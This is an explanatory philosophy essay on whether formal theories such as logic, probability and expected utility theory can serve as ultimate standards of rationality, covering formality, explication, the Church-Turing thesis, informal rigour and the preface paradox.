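# Whether Formal Models of Rationality Can Be Ultimate Standards for Thought and Action

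## Formal theories of rationality and the question of an ultimate standard

A formal model of rationality is a mathematical theory that philosophers, economists and statisticians use to say how an agent should believe or choose. Classical logic specifies which conclusions follow from which premises. Probability theory constrains how confident an agent may be in several claims at once and, together with a rule for learning, how that confidence should change with new evidence. Expected utility theory ranks the acts available to an agent who is uncertain of their outcomes. These theories took their modern form within about twenty years. Andrey Kolmogorov axiomatised probability in 1933, Alfred Tarski's account of logical consequence dates from 1936, and Leonard Savage published the best-known version of expected utility theory in 1954.

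Philosophers mostly treat these theories as normative, meaning that they concern what people ought to do or believe, or have reason to, rather than what they actually do or believe. People often break the rules, but this does not refute the theories, just as mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic. It is harder to say whether the rules themselves should be judged by some further standard. When a formal theory conflicts with a careful person's judgement, perhaps the person should defer to the theory, or perhaps the theory is wrong. An ultimate standard is a standard for judging reasoning that is not itself subject to any further standard, and the dispute is over whether any formal theory could be one.

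### Logic, probability and expected utility

A conclusion is a logical consequence of some premises when it is true in every model in which all the premises are true. A model consists of a collection of objects and an interpretation, which assigns objects to names and sets of objects to predicates. Words such as "and", "not" and "all" keep the same meaning in every model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example: if we charge high fees for university, only the rich will enrol; we charge high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. No reinterpretation of the two component sentences makes both premises true and the conclusion false. Swapping the second premise with the conclusion makes the argument invalid, because in some models only the rich enrol although fees are low.

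Probability needs a little more machinery. A credence is a degree of belief, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all the possibilities under consideration, and treat a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. Kolmogorov's axioms for the finite case, as they appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, are then:

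- $P(A) \ge 0$ for every proposition $A$;
- $P(\Omega) = 1$;
- $P(A \cup B) = P(A) + P(B)$ whenever $A$ and $B$ have no possibility in common.

These are axioms about functions, and nothing in them mentions belief. The norm that a person's credences ought to obey them is a further claim, which philosophers call probabilism. A second norm, conditionalization, governs learning. When an agent learns $E$ and nothing else, and $P(E)$ was above zero, the new credence in any $A$ should be

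$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = \frac{P(A \cap E)}{P(E)}.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides updating credences on evidence into three steps: setting the credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, multiplying the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1, and recalculating the credences in propositions from the results.

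Suppose someone is about to go on a long walk and has not yet looked outside. She has the following credences (the numbers are invented).

| | dark sky | clear sky |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| no rain | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Her credence in rain is 0.4. She then looks out and sees a dark sky, so her credences in the right-hand column, where the sky isn't dark, drop to zero. The remaining credences add up to 0.5, so she doubles them to make them sum to 1, which gives 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. Before she looked, rain under a dark sky was one and a half times as likely as no rain under a dark sky. That ratio stays the same because seeing the dark sky gave her no reason to change it.

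Should she take an umbrella? Expected utility theory needs a list of acts, a list of states of the world that are out of her control, and a utility for each outcome, which is a number measuring how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state that leads to it:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, u(O_{A,j}).$$

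An agent should choose an act for which this sum is highest, or one of them if several tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the umbrella case with a 0.6 probability of rain and these utilities:

| | rain (0.6) | no rain (0.4) | expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

So she should take it. Before she looked out of the window, she gave rain a probability of 0.4, and taking it would have scored 5 and leaving it 6. Looking at the sky therefore changed what she ought to do.

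If the probabilities stay the same but the utilities become 2 for getting wet, 4 for carrying the umbrella and 8 for walking dry without it, leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4. The outcomes are ranked as before, but the spacing between them has changed. On the first scale, carrying the umbrella is halfway between the other two outcomes, so the walker would be indifferent between carrying it and a fair coin toss between getting wet and walking dry without it. On the second, it is a third of the way up, so she should carry it only if her credence in rain is above two thirds. Most decision theorists now read utility as a measure of preferences like these. They rely on representation theorems, which show that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility.

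The formal theory did not produce the 0.3 in the first table or the 5 in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the normative theory as a "minimal account of rationality" that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Buchak's *Decision Theory* compares this with logic: just as a person's beliefs can be consistent but poorly supported by her evidence, her preferences can satisfy every axiom but rest on foolish credences or odd desires. For example, a walker who had always thought that dark skies mean fine weather could update her beliefs and maximise expected utility without error, and still get caught in the rain.

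### What people use decision theory for

The walker in the example used the theory to decide what to do. A friend might use it afterwards to judge whether she chose rationally, and a stranger who watched her for a month might use it to infer what she believes and wants. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, calls these the action-guiding, normative and interpretive uses. Buchak groups guiding and assessing together as the normative use and adds a descriptive use, found mainly in psychology and economics. Researchers in those fields want to model what people actually do, and have largely abandoned expected utility as unrealistic.

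The interpretive use of a formal theory requires only that a person be roughly rational. Buchak imagines a man who generally carries an umbrella when the reported chance of rain is at least 50%, but who once leaves it at home when he thinks rain is almost certain. An interpreter would say that he finds carrying the umbrella only moderately burdensome compared with getting wet, and would attribute the lapse to carelessness or weakness of will. Someone using the theory to assess him, however, wants to know whether all his preferences comply with it, and on the day of the lapse they did not.

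José Luis Bermúdez argued in a 2009 book that one theory cannot do all these jobs. Buchak (2009) sets out his argument in a review that shares the book's title, *Decision Theory and Rationality*. The mathematical core of decision theory leaves open, among other things, when two outcomes count as the same. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between responses to a disease that threatens 600 lives. Saving 200 people for certain and losing 400 for certain are the same result, but people tended to take the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and to gamble on a one-in-three chance of saving everyone when they were described as lives lost. A theorist has to count the two descriptions as different outcomes to predict those choices, but as the same outcome to assess them, assuming that mere wording ought not to matter.

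Bermúdez raised two similar problems, about what utility measures and how choices at different times should fit together. He concluded from all three that no way of completing the theory serves even two of its purposes at once. Buchak finds this mostly convincing, but she is less persuaded by his further claim that decision theory therefore cannot serve any of them. That claim relies on the idea that a standard is valid for assessing people only if it can also guide their deliberation. But on Bermúdez's own account, we assess how people set up their decision problems even though no decision theory helps them deliberate about that. Buchak thinks it more plausible that a theory can be a sound standard of assessment without being much use as a guide.

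### Criterion and procedure

Moral philosophers had already met a version of her point. A criterion states what makes a choice right or rational, whereas a procedure is a series of steps for arriving at one. Critics of act-utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences, had objected that applying it leads to difficulties and paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such arguments fail because they do not distinguish the criterion from the procedure. Thoma makes the same distinction for expected utility and credits Herbert Simon with drawing attention to it. If most people are bad at working out expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb, the theory could be a good criterion but a bad procedure. A walker who takes her umbrella whenever the sky is dark, without calculating anything, may meet the criterion every time.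 Conditionalization likewise requires that an agent's credences change *as if* she had zeroed and rescaled them, however she actually reached them.

The umbrella table is a drastic simplification. The walker may also care whether the wind will wreck the umbrella, or whether she will leave it on a bus. Savage called a decision problem that specifies everything relevant to the agent a "grand world" problem, and no one ever solves one. James Joyce, whose view Thoma reports, holds that an agent may rationally work with a smaller problem to the extent that she is justified in believing it would give the same answer as the grand-world problem. Thoma suggests that this may be too strict for guiding action. An agent might reasonably use the smaller problem even if she expects its answer to differ, provided the answer is close enough and the saving in effort is worthwhile. In either case, she must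 judge whether the smaller problem is adequate, and she cannot get that judgment from the smaller problem itself.

People have to rely on informal judgement (reasoning without applying explicitly stated rules) before they can use expected utility, but this does not by itself rule out expected utility as the ultimate standard. A defender can grant that every real decision involves guesswork and rules of thumb, and still hold that expected utility is what makes the guesses good or bad. An argument against expected utility as the ultimate standard therefore has to show that it fails as a criterion for judging decisions, not just that people cannot make decisions with it alone.

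### What finality would involve

It is easy to confuse three claims about a formal theory: that it is useful, that it is correct within its range, and that nothing outside it can overrule it. Expected utility theory is useful, and economists have used it to explain the demand for insurance, for instance. Buchak reports that Patrick Maher doubts there is a knock-down intuitive argument for the theory and would justify it by the results it produces. But useful theories can be false, and a correct criterion might be too unwieldy to use. A theory can also be correct within its range without being the final standard. Someone could accept every verdict of expected utility theory about means and still hold that certain ends are irrational in themselves, in which case the theory would be, as Thoma puts it, at best incomplete.

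To call a formal theory of rationality an ultimate standard is to claim that nothing can overrule it. The early history of the subject shows how a theory can be overruled. Blaise Pascal's rule was to value a gamble at its expected amount of money. Nicolas Bernoulli then described a lottery, now known as the St. Petersburg lottery, that pays 1 dollar with probability 1/2, 2 dollars with probability 1/4, 4 dollars with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 50 cents to the expected amount, and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so Pascal's rule implies that a person should pay any finite sum for a ticket, which almost nobody believes. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should maximise expected utility instead, with utility equal to the logarithm of a person's total wealth. On his formula, the ticket is worth only 2 dollars to someone who owns nothing else.

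Bernoulli rejected the rule of maximizing expected money because it conflicted with a judgement that no one had derived from a formula. Those who think a formal model can be the ultimate standard can consistently reply that expected utility was the right standard all along, so nothing ultimate was overruled. But Bernoulli and his readers still needed some reason to prefer the new formula, and they could not have got it from the old one.

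The modern theory faces a different problem, because its axioms rule nothing out until someone specifies which outcomes count as different. Buchak discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because Rome bores him, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he does not want to be a coward. These preferences are circular, which expected utility theory forbids. But staying at home when the alternative was Rome is arguably a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering, and if they count as two outcomes, the preferences are no longer circular. If outcomes can always be distinguished this way, nobody can ever violate the theory.

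Broome's remedy is to distinguish two outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. This works, but someone has to judge which preferences are rational before the axioms apply, and that judgement seems to be the kind of further standard that an ultimate theory was supposed to do without. Other philosophers would distinguish outcomes wherever the agent actually prefers one to the other, which replaces the judgement about rationality with a fact about Maurice's psychology. So the case does not refute the claim that a formal theory could be an ultimate standard, but it does show that the axioms alone could not be that standard.

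Some philosophers hold that the formal theory is final, and that maximising expected utility is what it is to fit means to ends, an answer that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "rational bedrock". Others regard the theory as a model or tool that people should use where it helps and put aside where its idealisations mislead. Still others treat its verdicts as one input to an informal judgement, which may go against them. Some also hope that a better formal theory could incorporate that judgement.

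Bayesian epistemology, the study of norms for credences, is a small test of that hope. Bayesians aim to use little or nothing beyond probabilism and conditionalization, but these two norms are too weak for some ordinary reasoning. If an agent has seen a hundred black ravens and no others, the norms don't determine whether she should become more confident that the next raven will be black, because that depends on her initial credences. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit any coherent initial credences. Objective Bayesians add a principle of indifference, which roughly requires agents to spread their credences evenly over certain possibilities unless they have a reason not to, and some Bayesians would also build other intellectual virtues into the norms. The principle of indifference has long been controversial, and the probability axioms can't settle the controversy, because credences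 can satisfy the axioms whether or not they follow the principle.

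## What makes a theory formal

Logic, probability theory and expected utility theory all count as formal, though not all for the same reason. Dutilh Novaes's *The Different Ways in which Logic is (said to be) Formal* (2011) identifies at least eight senses of the word in current discussions of logic alone. The history of the term does little to help choose among them. Hodges's *A formality* (1999) reports that Kant rarely used the phrase "formal logic", that it came into regular use in Britain and New England in the second half of the nineteenth century, and that different writers meant different things by it.

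Four senses of "formal" matter for whether a theory of rationality can be an ultimate standard. People call a theory formal because its arguments are valid by their form alone, because it is neutral about subject matter, because a mechanical procedure can check its results, or because it is stated mathematically. A theory can have one of these features without the others, so someone who confuses them can easily credit a theory with more authority than it has.

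### Form, mechanism and mathematics

An argument is valid by its form when every argument with the same pattern is valid. The argument about university fees had the pattern "if A, then B; A; therefore B", which is called modus ponens.

MacFarlane (2000) points out in *What Does It Mean to Say That Logic Is Formal?* that this test depends on which words one holds fixed. Take the inference from "this substance turns litmus paper red" to "this substance is an acid". If only the name of the substance may vary, every instance is a good inference, so the inference passes even though it relies on chemistry. If "all" may vary too, then "all cats are mammals; all mammals are animals; therefore all cats are animals" fails. Someone has to decide which words are logical before the test can separate logic from chemistry.

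Rules are formal in the mechanical sense when a machine, or a person who knows nothing about the subject, could apply them using only the shapes of the symbols. A computer can check a step of modus ponens this way, and it can check steps in geometry or economics once someone has written those theories as rules for symbols. Rudolf Carnap at one time thought that logic still differed from physics, because nothing outside the rules of logic determines whether they are correct.

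MacFarlane answers Carnap with the example of "tonk", a connective that Arthur Prior invented in 1960. One rule for tonk allows the step from any sentence A to "A tonk B", and another allows the step from "A tonk B" to B. Together they allow any sentence to be derived from any other. For example, "snow is white" leads to "snow is white tonk the moon is cheese", which leads to "the moon is cheese". These rules are harmless in a game with symbols but hopeless as a guide to inference, because most sentences do not in fact follow from most others, and that isn't a fact about the rules of the game. So even purely mechanical rules are subject to a standard outside themselves once people use them to reason.

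Being stated in mathematics is an even weaker feature. If $P(A)$ is the fraction of a cake's weight that lies in piece $A$, then $P$ satisfies the probability axioms, although the cake has no beliefs. Logic also does not need mathematics, since the Stoics stated modus ponens in ordinary Greek.

### MacFarlane's three notions

The remaining option is to define formality as neutrality about subject matter. Gilbert Ryle called an expression topic-neutral if a foreigner who understood only expressions of that kind could get no clue from them about what a paragraph was about. But clues come in degrees, and even a past tense reveals something, so his test doesn't sharply separate topic-neutral expressions from others. MacFarlane argues that talk of neutrality, like talk of formality, conflates three different ideas.

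In one sense, logic is formal because it supplies norms for thought as such. On this view, which MacFarlane finds in Kant and Gottlob Frege, the laws of logic bind every thinker on every topic, just as the rules of chess apply to every move. The laws of physics bind only thought about matter, and a storyteller who imagines talking animals may set them aside. They are like advice on playing an endgame with two rooks, which applies to only a few chess positions. A player can break a rule of chess by oversight and still be playing chess, but someone whose moves are not subject to the rules at all is playing something else. People can also think illogically, but they are then thinking incorrectly.

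Another idea is that logical notions do not depend on which particular objects are involved. Mathematicians can make this exact with a method that Felix Klein proposed in 1872 for classifying geometries. An equilateral triangle stays equilateral if the plane is moved, turned or enlarged, but not if it is stretched in a single direction, so a geometry that allows such stretching cannot use the notion "equilateral". For logic, any exchange of objects is allowed. Suppose there are just two chickens and two cows, and only the chickens are in the barn. "All chickens are in the barn" is true, but it becomes false if the chickens and cows trade places, so "all chickens" is not a logical notion. "At least two things are in the barn" stays true under every exchange, and so do true statements built only from "everything", "something" and "is identical with".

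The last idea is that logic abstracts entirely from content. Kant held that the matter of a judgement is the concepts in it, that its form is the way the thinker combines them, and that logic considers only the form. It follows that logic alone gives no knowledge of the world. Carnap accepted this and extended it to mathematics, which allowed him to explain how people can know mathematics without observation even if all knowledge of facts comes from experience.

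Kant thought the three ideas went together, but a theory can satisfy one without satisfying all three. Frege held that logic binds all thought, but also that it has its own concepts and even objects, so for him it was neither indifferent to objects nor free of content. MacFarlane imagines someone who claims that the world happens to contain no more than some finite number of things. Swapping objects for one another never changes whether that claim is true, but a person who imagines a larger world makes no mistake in thinking. For the logical positivists around Carnap, the rules of logic had no content but bound only those who had adopted a particular language.

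The three examples fare differently on each test:

| | modus ponens | probability axioms | expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| same pattern in every case | yes | yes, for any propositions | yes, for any acts and outcomes |
| mechanically checkable | yes | yes, for a finite table of credences | yes, given a finite table of probabilities and utilities |
| needs mathematics | no | yes | yes |
| indifferent to which objects | yes | the axioms are, a person's credences usually are not | the formula is, a person's utilities are not |
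| free of content | yes for Kant and Carnap, no for Frege | only if arithmetic is | no, it concerns acts and preferences |
| binding on all thought | yes for Kant and Frege | only if all thought involves degrees of belief | only if all thought involves preferences |

The entries on indifference extend the exchange test from objects to possibilities and outcomes. If the walker with the umbrella swaps her credences in any two possibilities, the result still obeys the probability axioms. But her opinion changes if, for example, she swaps the 0.4 she gave to a clear sky without rain with the 0.1 she gave to a clear sky with rain. Only equal credences, 0.25 for each of her four possibilities, stay the same under every swap, and a principle of indifference over the four would prescribe those credences. If no exchange of outcomes may make a difference, every outcome has the same utility, so every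 act has the same expected utility and the theory recommends none over the others. Getting a recommendation from expected utility theory therefore requires assigning different utilities to different outcomes, which this kind of formality excludes.

### Formality and what one ought to think

Five of the six rows in the table imply nothing about what anyone ought to believe or do. The litmus inference has a reliable pattern, tonk has mechanical rules, and the cake obeys the probability axioms, but none of these facts obliges anyone to do anything. The claim about the number of things in the world is indifferent to objects, but it doesn't bind someone who is merely imagining. Freedom from content also creates no obligation, since on the positivists' view a person who disliked the rules could choose another language.

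Only the sense of "formal" that means providing norms for thought as such includes an "ought", and it does so by definition. If we call modus ponens formal in this sense, we are already claiming that every thinker ought to respect it, so we cannot give its formality as a reason for the claim. MacFarlane stresses that the claim is not trivial, because each subject matter might have its own norms, with no norm covering them all. Philosophers who accept the claim usually argue that logic binds thinkers because they are thinkers, and that argument has to be judged on its own merits.

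A formal system does not seem to need norms of inference, because logicians can agree on the mathematics of two systems and still disagree about how to reason. Classical logicians infer A from "not not-A", and intuitionists, who tie truth in mathematics to proof, refuse to. Both sides agree about which inferences are valid in each system, because those are mathematical facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, Hartry Field proposes that they disagree about a constraint on belief, namely whether someone may believe the premise without believing the conclusion. The same article notes that such constraints are hard to use to mark off logic, because some seem to apply to inferences that are not formally valid. A person who believes that a thing is red ought, in at least one sense, to believe that it is coloured, although logicians do not usually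 count that inference as valid by its form.

Formal theories also tend to be theories of ideal reasoners, but being formal and being ideal are separate properties. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr defines ideal epistemology as the study of what perfectly rational believers with unlimited computing power would believe, and non-ideal epistemology as the study of norms that most people can satisfy much of the time. Carr calls this distinction "strictly orthogonal" to the one between formal and informal work. Theorists of bounded rationality build mathematical models of limited reasoners, so their work is formal but not ideal. A philosopher can also ask in plain prose what a perfect reasoner would do on discovering that an equally careful colleague disagrees with her, which is ideal but not formal work.

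The distinction between formal and informal theories also differs from the distinction between coherence and substance. A coherence requirement demands only that a person's attitudes fit together, while a substantive principle favours some beliefs or aims over others that are equally coherent. "Do not contradict yourself" is a coherence requirement stated in ordinary English. The principle of indifference and Pascal's rule, which tells a person what to value, are both substantive, yet one can write each as an equation. A critic who objects that formal theories leave out substance is therefore objecting to the particular formal theories now in use. Someone could add more substance to the mathematics, but would then have to defend what they added.

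### Explication and the charge of changing the subject

Carnap gave the standard account of how an exact concept can replace a vague one, a process he called explication. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he set out four requirements. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, have exact rules of use, be fruitful (help people state many general laws), and be as simple as the other requirements allow. The similarity need not be close. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which had once covered whales, with a narrower one because the animals in the narrower class have far more in common. Carnap thought that one could not prove an explication correct, because the old concept is inexact and so there is no exact fact for the new one to match. One can ask only how satisfactory the replacement is.

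P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a precise one changes the subject. Someone puzzled by the everyday concept wants to understand that concept, and a precise substitute does not solve the puzzle. Strawson compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes, while a constructed language is like a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices. He argued that nobody should refuse the better tool for a job that needs it.

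Strawson's worry applies to rationality. Many people are rational much of the time by everyday standards, but nobody is by the standards of ideal epistemology. Carr lists this among the challenges that the field has to answer, since either everyday judgements are badly wrong or the theorists mean something else by "rational". A defender of explication can accept the difference in meaning. But if the formal theory is to settle disputes that people have in everyday terms, the defender has to show that the new concept serves the purposes for which people wanted the old one, not just that it is more exact. Computability is the case where someone has come closest to showing this.

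### Computability

Mathematicians have used algorithms, such as the method for long division, since antiquity. They did not need to define "algorithm" to show that a problem had one, because they could produce the algorithm and let others try it. But proving that a problem has no algorithm requires a claim about all possible algorithms, and therefore some account of what an algorithm is.

Alan Turing provided one in 1936. He imagined a person calculating with pencil and paper and reduced the activity to its elements. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a finite alphabet of symbols and a finite number of internal states. At each step it scans one square, and its state and the scanned symbol determine what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Suppose the tape holds three strokes, standing for the number 3, and the machine starts at the leftmost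 one. Its instructions are to move right when it scans a stroke, and to write a stroke and halt when it scans a blank. It leaves four strokes on the tape, and in general it computes $n + 1$ from $n$.

According to Boker and Dershowitz (2022), the resulting thesis, named after Turing and Alonzo Church, is roughly that a Turing machine can attain the results of every effective computation, and vice versa. Turing argued for the restrictions from the limits of the person calculating. If there were infinitely many symbols, some would be too similar to tell apart. A person also cannot take in an unlimited stretch of paper at a glance, or shift attention an unlimited distance across it and find the right place. Other definitions, including Church's and that of the recursive functions, which are built up from simple arithmetical operations, turned out to cover the same functions. In ninety years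 no one has produced a convincing counterexample. The definition was also fruitful in Carnap's sense. In 1936, Church and Turing each proved that no algorithm can decide, for every argument in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some"), whether it is valid.

The Church-Turing thesis is still not an ordinary theorem. "Recursive" and "Turing machine" have mathematical definitions, but "effective computation" does not, so the thesis cannot be proved from definitions alone. A proof would also need at least one premise that connects effective computation to the mathematically defined notions.

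### Informal rigour

Georg Kreisel thought that such premises could be rigorous without being formal. His method, which he called informal rigour, was to analyse an intuitive notion as precisely as possible, write down the properties it evidently has, and reason from those. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces his best-known arguments of this kind to a 1967 paper, and *Human-Effective Computability* cites a later passage in which he counted Turing's analysis as a particular success of the method.

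Kreisel's own example was validity. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, sets it out in three steps, for arguments in first-order logic:

1. If an argument has a proof in a standard system, it is valid in the informal sense, because each rule of the system evidently preserves truth.
2. If an argument is valid in the informal sense, no reinterpretation of its words as being about the natural numbers makes its premises true and its conclusion false.
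3. If no such reinterpretation exists, the argument has a proof in the standard system.

The informal notion lies between two exact ones. The third step, which follows from the completeness theorem for first-order logic, shows that the two exact notions coincide, so all three cover the same arguments. The first two steps involve the informal notion and rest on judgement, but hardly any classical logician would dispute those judgements.

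Smith believes that the same kind of argument works for computability. Every recursive function is computable in the informal sense, since anyone could follow the program for it. The hard part is finding an exact condition that every computable function must meet. Turing's description is too narrow because his tape has a fixed shape, while people who calculate by hand insert extra sheets and throw others away. Smith instead uses conditions that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii worked out in the 1950s. Symbols from a finite alphabet occupy cells, which may form any network with a limit on the number of links out of each cell. Each step may completely rebuild a patch of the network below some fixed size, and the next patch must lie within some fixed distance. A finite list of instructions governs the process.

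The limits can be as large as one likes, even the size of a galaxy, so the conditions allow many procedures that nobody would call simple. That is acceptable because the argument requires only that the conditions cover every algorithm. Every function computed by a procedure that meets the conditions is still recursive, because one can code each stage of the procedure as a number, compute the codes by recursive functions, search for the stage at which the procedure halts, and decode the answer.

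Smith counts this as a proof of Church's thesis. He observes that mathematicians already speak of proving that every recursive function is computable, which also links an informal notion with a formal one. Chow disagreed in a 2016 mailing-list exchange, *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, arguing that only the reasoning about the exact notions is mathematics and that someone still has to affirm that the informal notion lies between them. *The Church Thesis* (Urquhart 2001) outlines another route, which it connects with Kreisel. This is to find axioms that the intuitive notion clearly satisfies, then prove that every concept satisfying them covers the same functions. But "clearly satisfies" is again an informal judgement. Both sides grant that the argument needs premises that no formal system supplies, and they disagree about whether an argument with such premises counts as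 a proof.

Even a successful squeezing argument establishes only that two concepts cover the same cases. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts Church's thesis but denies that Turing's work analyses the concept of computability. Turing machines handle symbols, so someone has to specify which symbols stand for which numbers. If the numeral for $n$ carried a special mark exactly when the $n$th program eventually halts, a trivial machine could "solve" a problem that no machine can solve with ordinary numerals. To exclude such notations, we must require the correlation between symbols and numbers to be computable, so the analysis relies on the concept it is meant to explain.

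Strawson's objection also still partly holds. People's first, untutored idea of computing leaves open whether humans or machines do the computing and whether it must finish in a reasonable time. Smith applies the squeeze only after someone has refined that idea into the notion of following simple, explicit instructions without limits of time or paper. Other refinements were possible, and Smith says plainly that this one does not merely spell out what everyone had meant. He claims that after this refinement, which is still informal, there was no further choice to make.

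Rational credence does not yet have a squeezing argument. Such an argument would need one condition that rationality plainly requires, another that is plainly enough for rationality, and a theorem showing that the first implies the second. Bayesians would say that rationality requires obeying the probability axioms and conditionalizing. But the walker who has always thought that dark skies mean fine weather does both, and she is not plainly rational, so no theorem can show that doing both implies a condition that is plainly enough. Adding the principle of indifference would exclude her, but subjective Bayesians would not grant that rationality requires it.

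## From logical facts to norms for belief

Logical consequence is defined in terms of premises, conclusions, models and truth, not belief. Using it to criticise how a person thinks therefore requires a further claim about what people ought to believe when one thing follows from another. Philosophers long took some such claim for granted, because someone who contradicts herself, or who refuses to accept an obvious consequence of her own views, seems to have made a mistake.

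In the 1980s the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that this impression comes from confusing logic, which is a theory of what follows from what, with a theory of reasoning, which is about how people should form, keep and give up beliefs. Harman wanted a theory of reasoning to consist of advice that people could follow. Modus ponens is a relation among sentences that holds whether or not anyone believes them, and it contains no instructions. Harman's challenge is to explain how such facts bear on reasoning at all. *Consequence and normative guidance* (Steinberger 2017) separates this challenge from Harman's further question of whether logic bears on reasoning in a special way that other subjects do not.

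Logicians have built systems that explicitly represent beliefs and how they change, so one might reply that Harman's view of logic was too narrow. Harman was sceptical of these systems. Steinberger is not, but he points out that each of them rests on an assumption, often tacit, about how logic constrains belief. If so, the system can't also be the reason for accepting that assumption.

### Harman's objections

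The obvious way to connect logic with norms for belief is the principle that a person ought to believe whatever her beliefs logically imply. The rationale is that people reason in order to have true beliefs, and whatever follows from true beliefs is also true. Most of the objections to this principle appear in Harman's writings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups them under four headings.

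Suppose a university administrator believes that the university charges high fees, and that if it does, only the rich will enrol. According to the simple principle, she ought to believe that only the rich will enrol. But she then looks at the enrolment records and finds hundreds of students from poor families. She ought to give up her belief about the effect of fees rather than ignore the records. The argument is still valid, which is why she has to give something up, but she needs the records to work out which belief to give up.

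John Broome found a related problem. Every claim implies itself, so under the simple principle a person ought to believe whatever she already believes. If the administrator came to believe on a whim that the chancellor is a spy, then by that principle she ought to believe it.

The next objection is about clutter. "The university charges high fees" implies "the university charges high fees or pigs can fly" and infinitely many other claims that are just as useless. A person has limited time and memory, and it would be irrational to use them to derive and store these claims.

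Other consequences matter but are too hard for anyone to derive. The axioms of arithmetic might imply a surprising and important theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If, as many philosophers hold, people are only obliged to do what they can do, then someone who believes the axioms is not obliged to believe the theorem. The same goes for a demand that beliefs be consistent, because a contradiction can be as hard to find as a proof.

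Harman's remaining objection is that people can sometimes reasonably hold beliefs they know to be inconsistent. The standard example is the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965.

### The preface paradox

An author has written a carefully researched history book containing 100 claims. She has a credence of 0.99 in each claim, and the claims are independent, so an error in one would not make an error in another more or less likely. Her credence that all of them are true should then be

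$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

She should therefore be about 63% confident that the book contains at least one error. That may be too low to count as believing it, but if the book made 500 such claims, she should be more than 99% confident that it contained an error. In the preface to the longer book, she sincerely writes that some mistakes surely remain.

She now believes each claim in the book, and she also believes that at least one of them is false. These beliefs can't all be true. She could make them consistent by dropping one of the claims, but she has no evidence against any particular one. She could instead drop the belief that there is an error, but then she would be ignoring good evidence that she is fallible. Worse still, her claims together imply their conjunction, the single claim that all of them are true, so according to the simple principle she ought to believe it even though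 she has excellent grounds for thinking it false.

Many philosophers respond by replacing belief with credence. Hartry Field proposes that when premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$ imply a conclusion $C$, a person's credences ought to satisfy

$$cr(C) \ge cr(A_1) + \dots + cr(A_n) - (n-1).$$

This is easier to understand in terms of doubt. Let a person's doubt about a claim be 1 minus her credence in it. A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of the doubts about each. So the doubt about the conclusion should be no greater than the doubts about the premises added together. If the author has a doubt of 0.01 about every claim, the inequality gives these limits for her credence in the conjunction:

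| number of claims | lowest credence allowed | credence if the claims are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |

The zero in the last row can actually occur. Suppose a reliable fact-checker tells the author that exactly one of her 100 claims is false, but not which one. She can still have a credence of 0.99 in each claim, and she should have a credence of 0 in their conjunction. On this account she has made no mistake, because small doubts about many premises can add up to a large doubt about what they imply.

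Field's inequality handles the preface paradox well, but it brings back an earlier difficulty. A logical truth follows from no premises, so with $n = 0$ the inequality requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those that nobody could ever prove. The inequality also follows from the probability axioms, so someone who asks why her credences should satisfy it needs a reason to obey those axioms. Harman would not have accepted it as advice. He thought that people do not reason with degrees of confidence because doing so is too complicated for them, and that principles of reasoning must therefore concern plain belief.

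### Bridge principles

A bridge principle links a fact about logical consequence to a norm for belief. John MacFarlane introduced the term in an unpublished 2004 paper, where he also worked out the possible bridge principles. To show that no bridge principle works, Harman has to consider more than the simplest one.

Every principle in MacFarlane's classification begins "if $A_1, \dots, A_n$ imply $C$, then" and continues with a norm. He varies the norm in three respects. The first is strength, since a person either *ought* to have some attitude, *may* have it, or only has *a reason* to have it, which other reasons can outweigh. The second is whether the attitude is believing the conclusion or merely not disbelieving it. These are different because a person who has never thought about a claim, or who suspends judgement on it, neither believes nor disbelieves it. The third is scope, meaning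 how much of the sentence the word "ought" (or "may", or "has a reason") governs. MacFarlane considers three options for scope, which makes eighteen principles.

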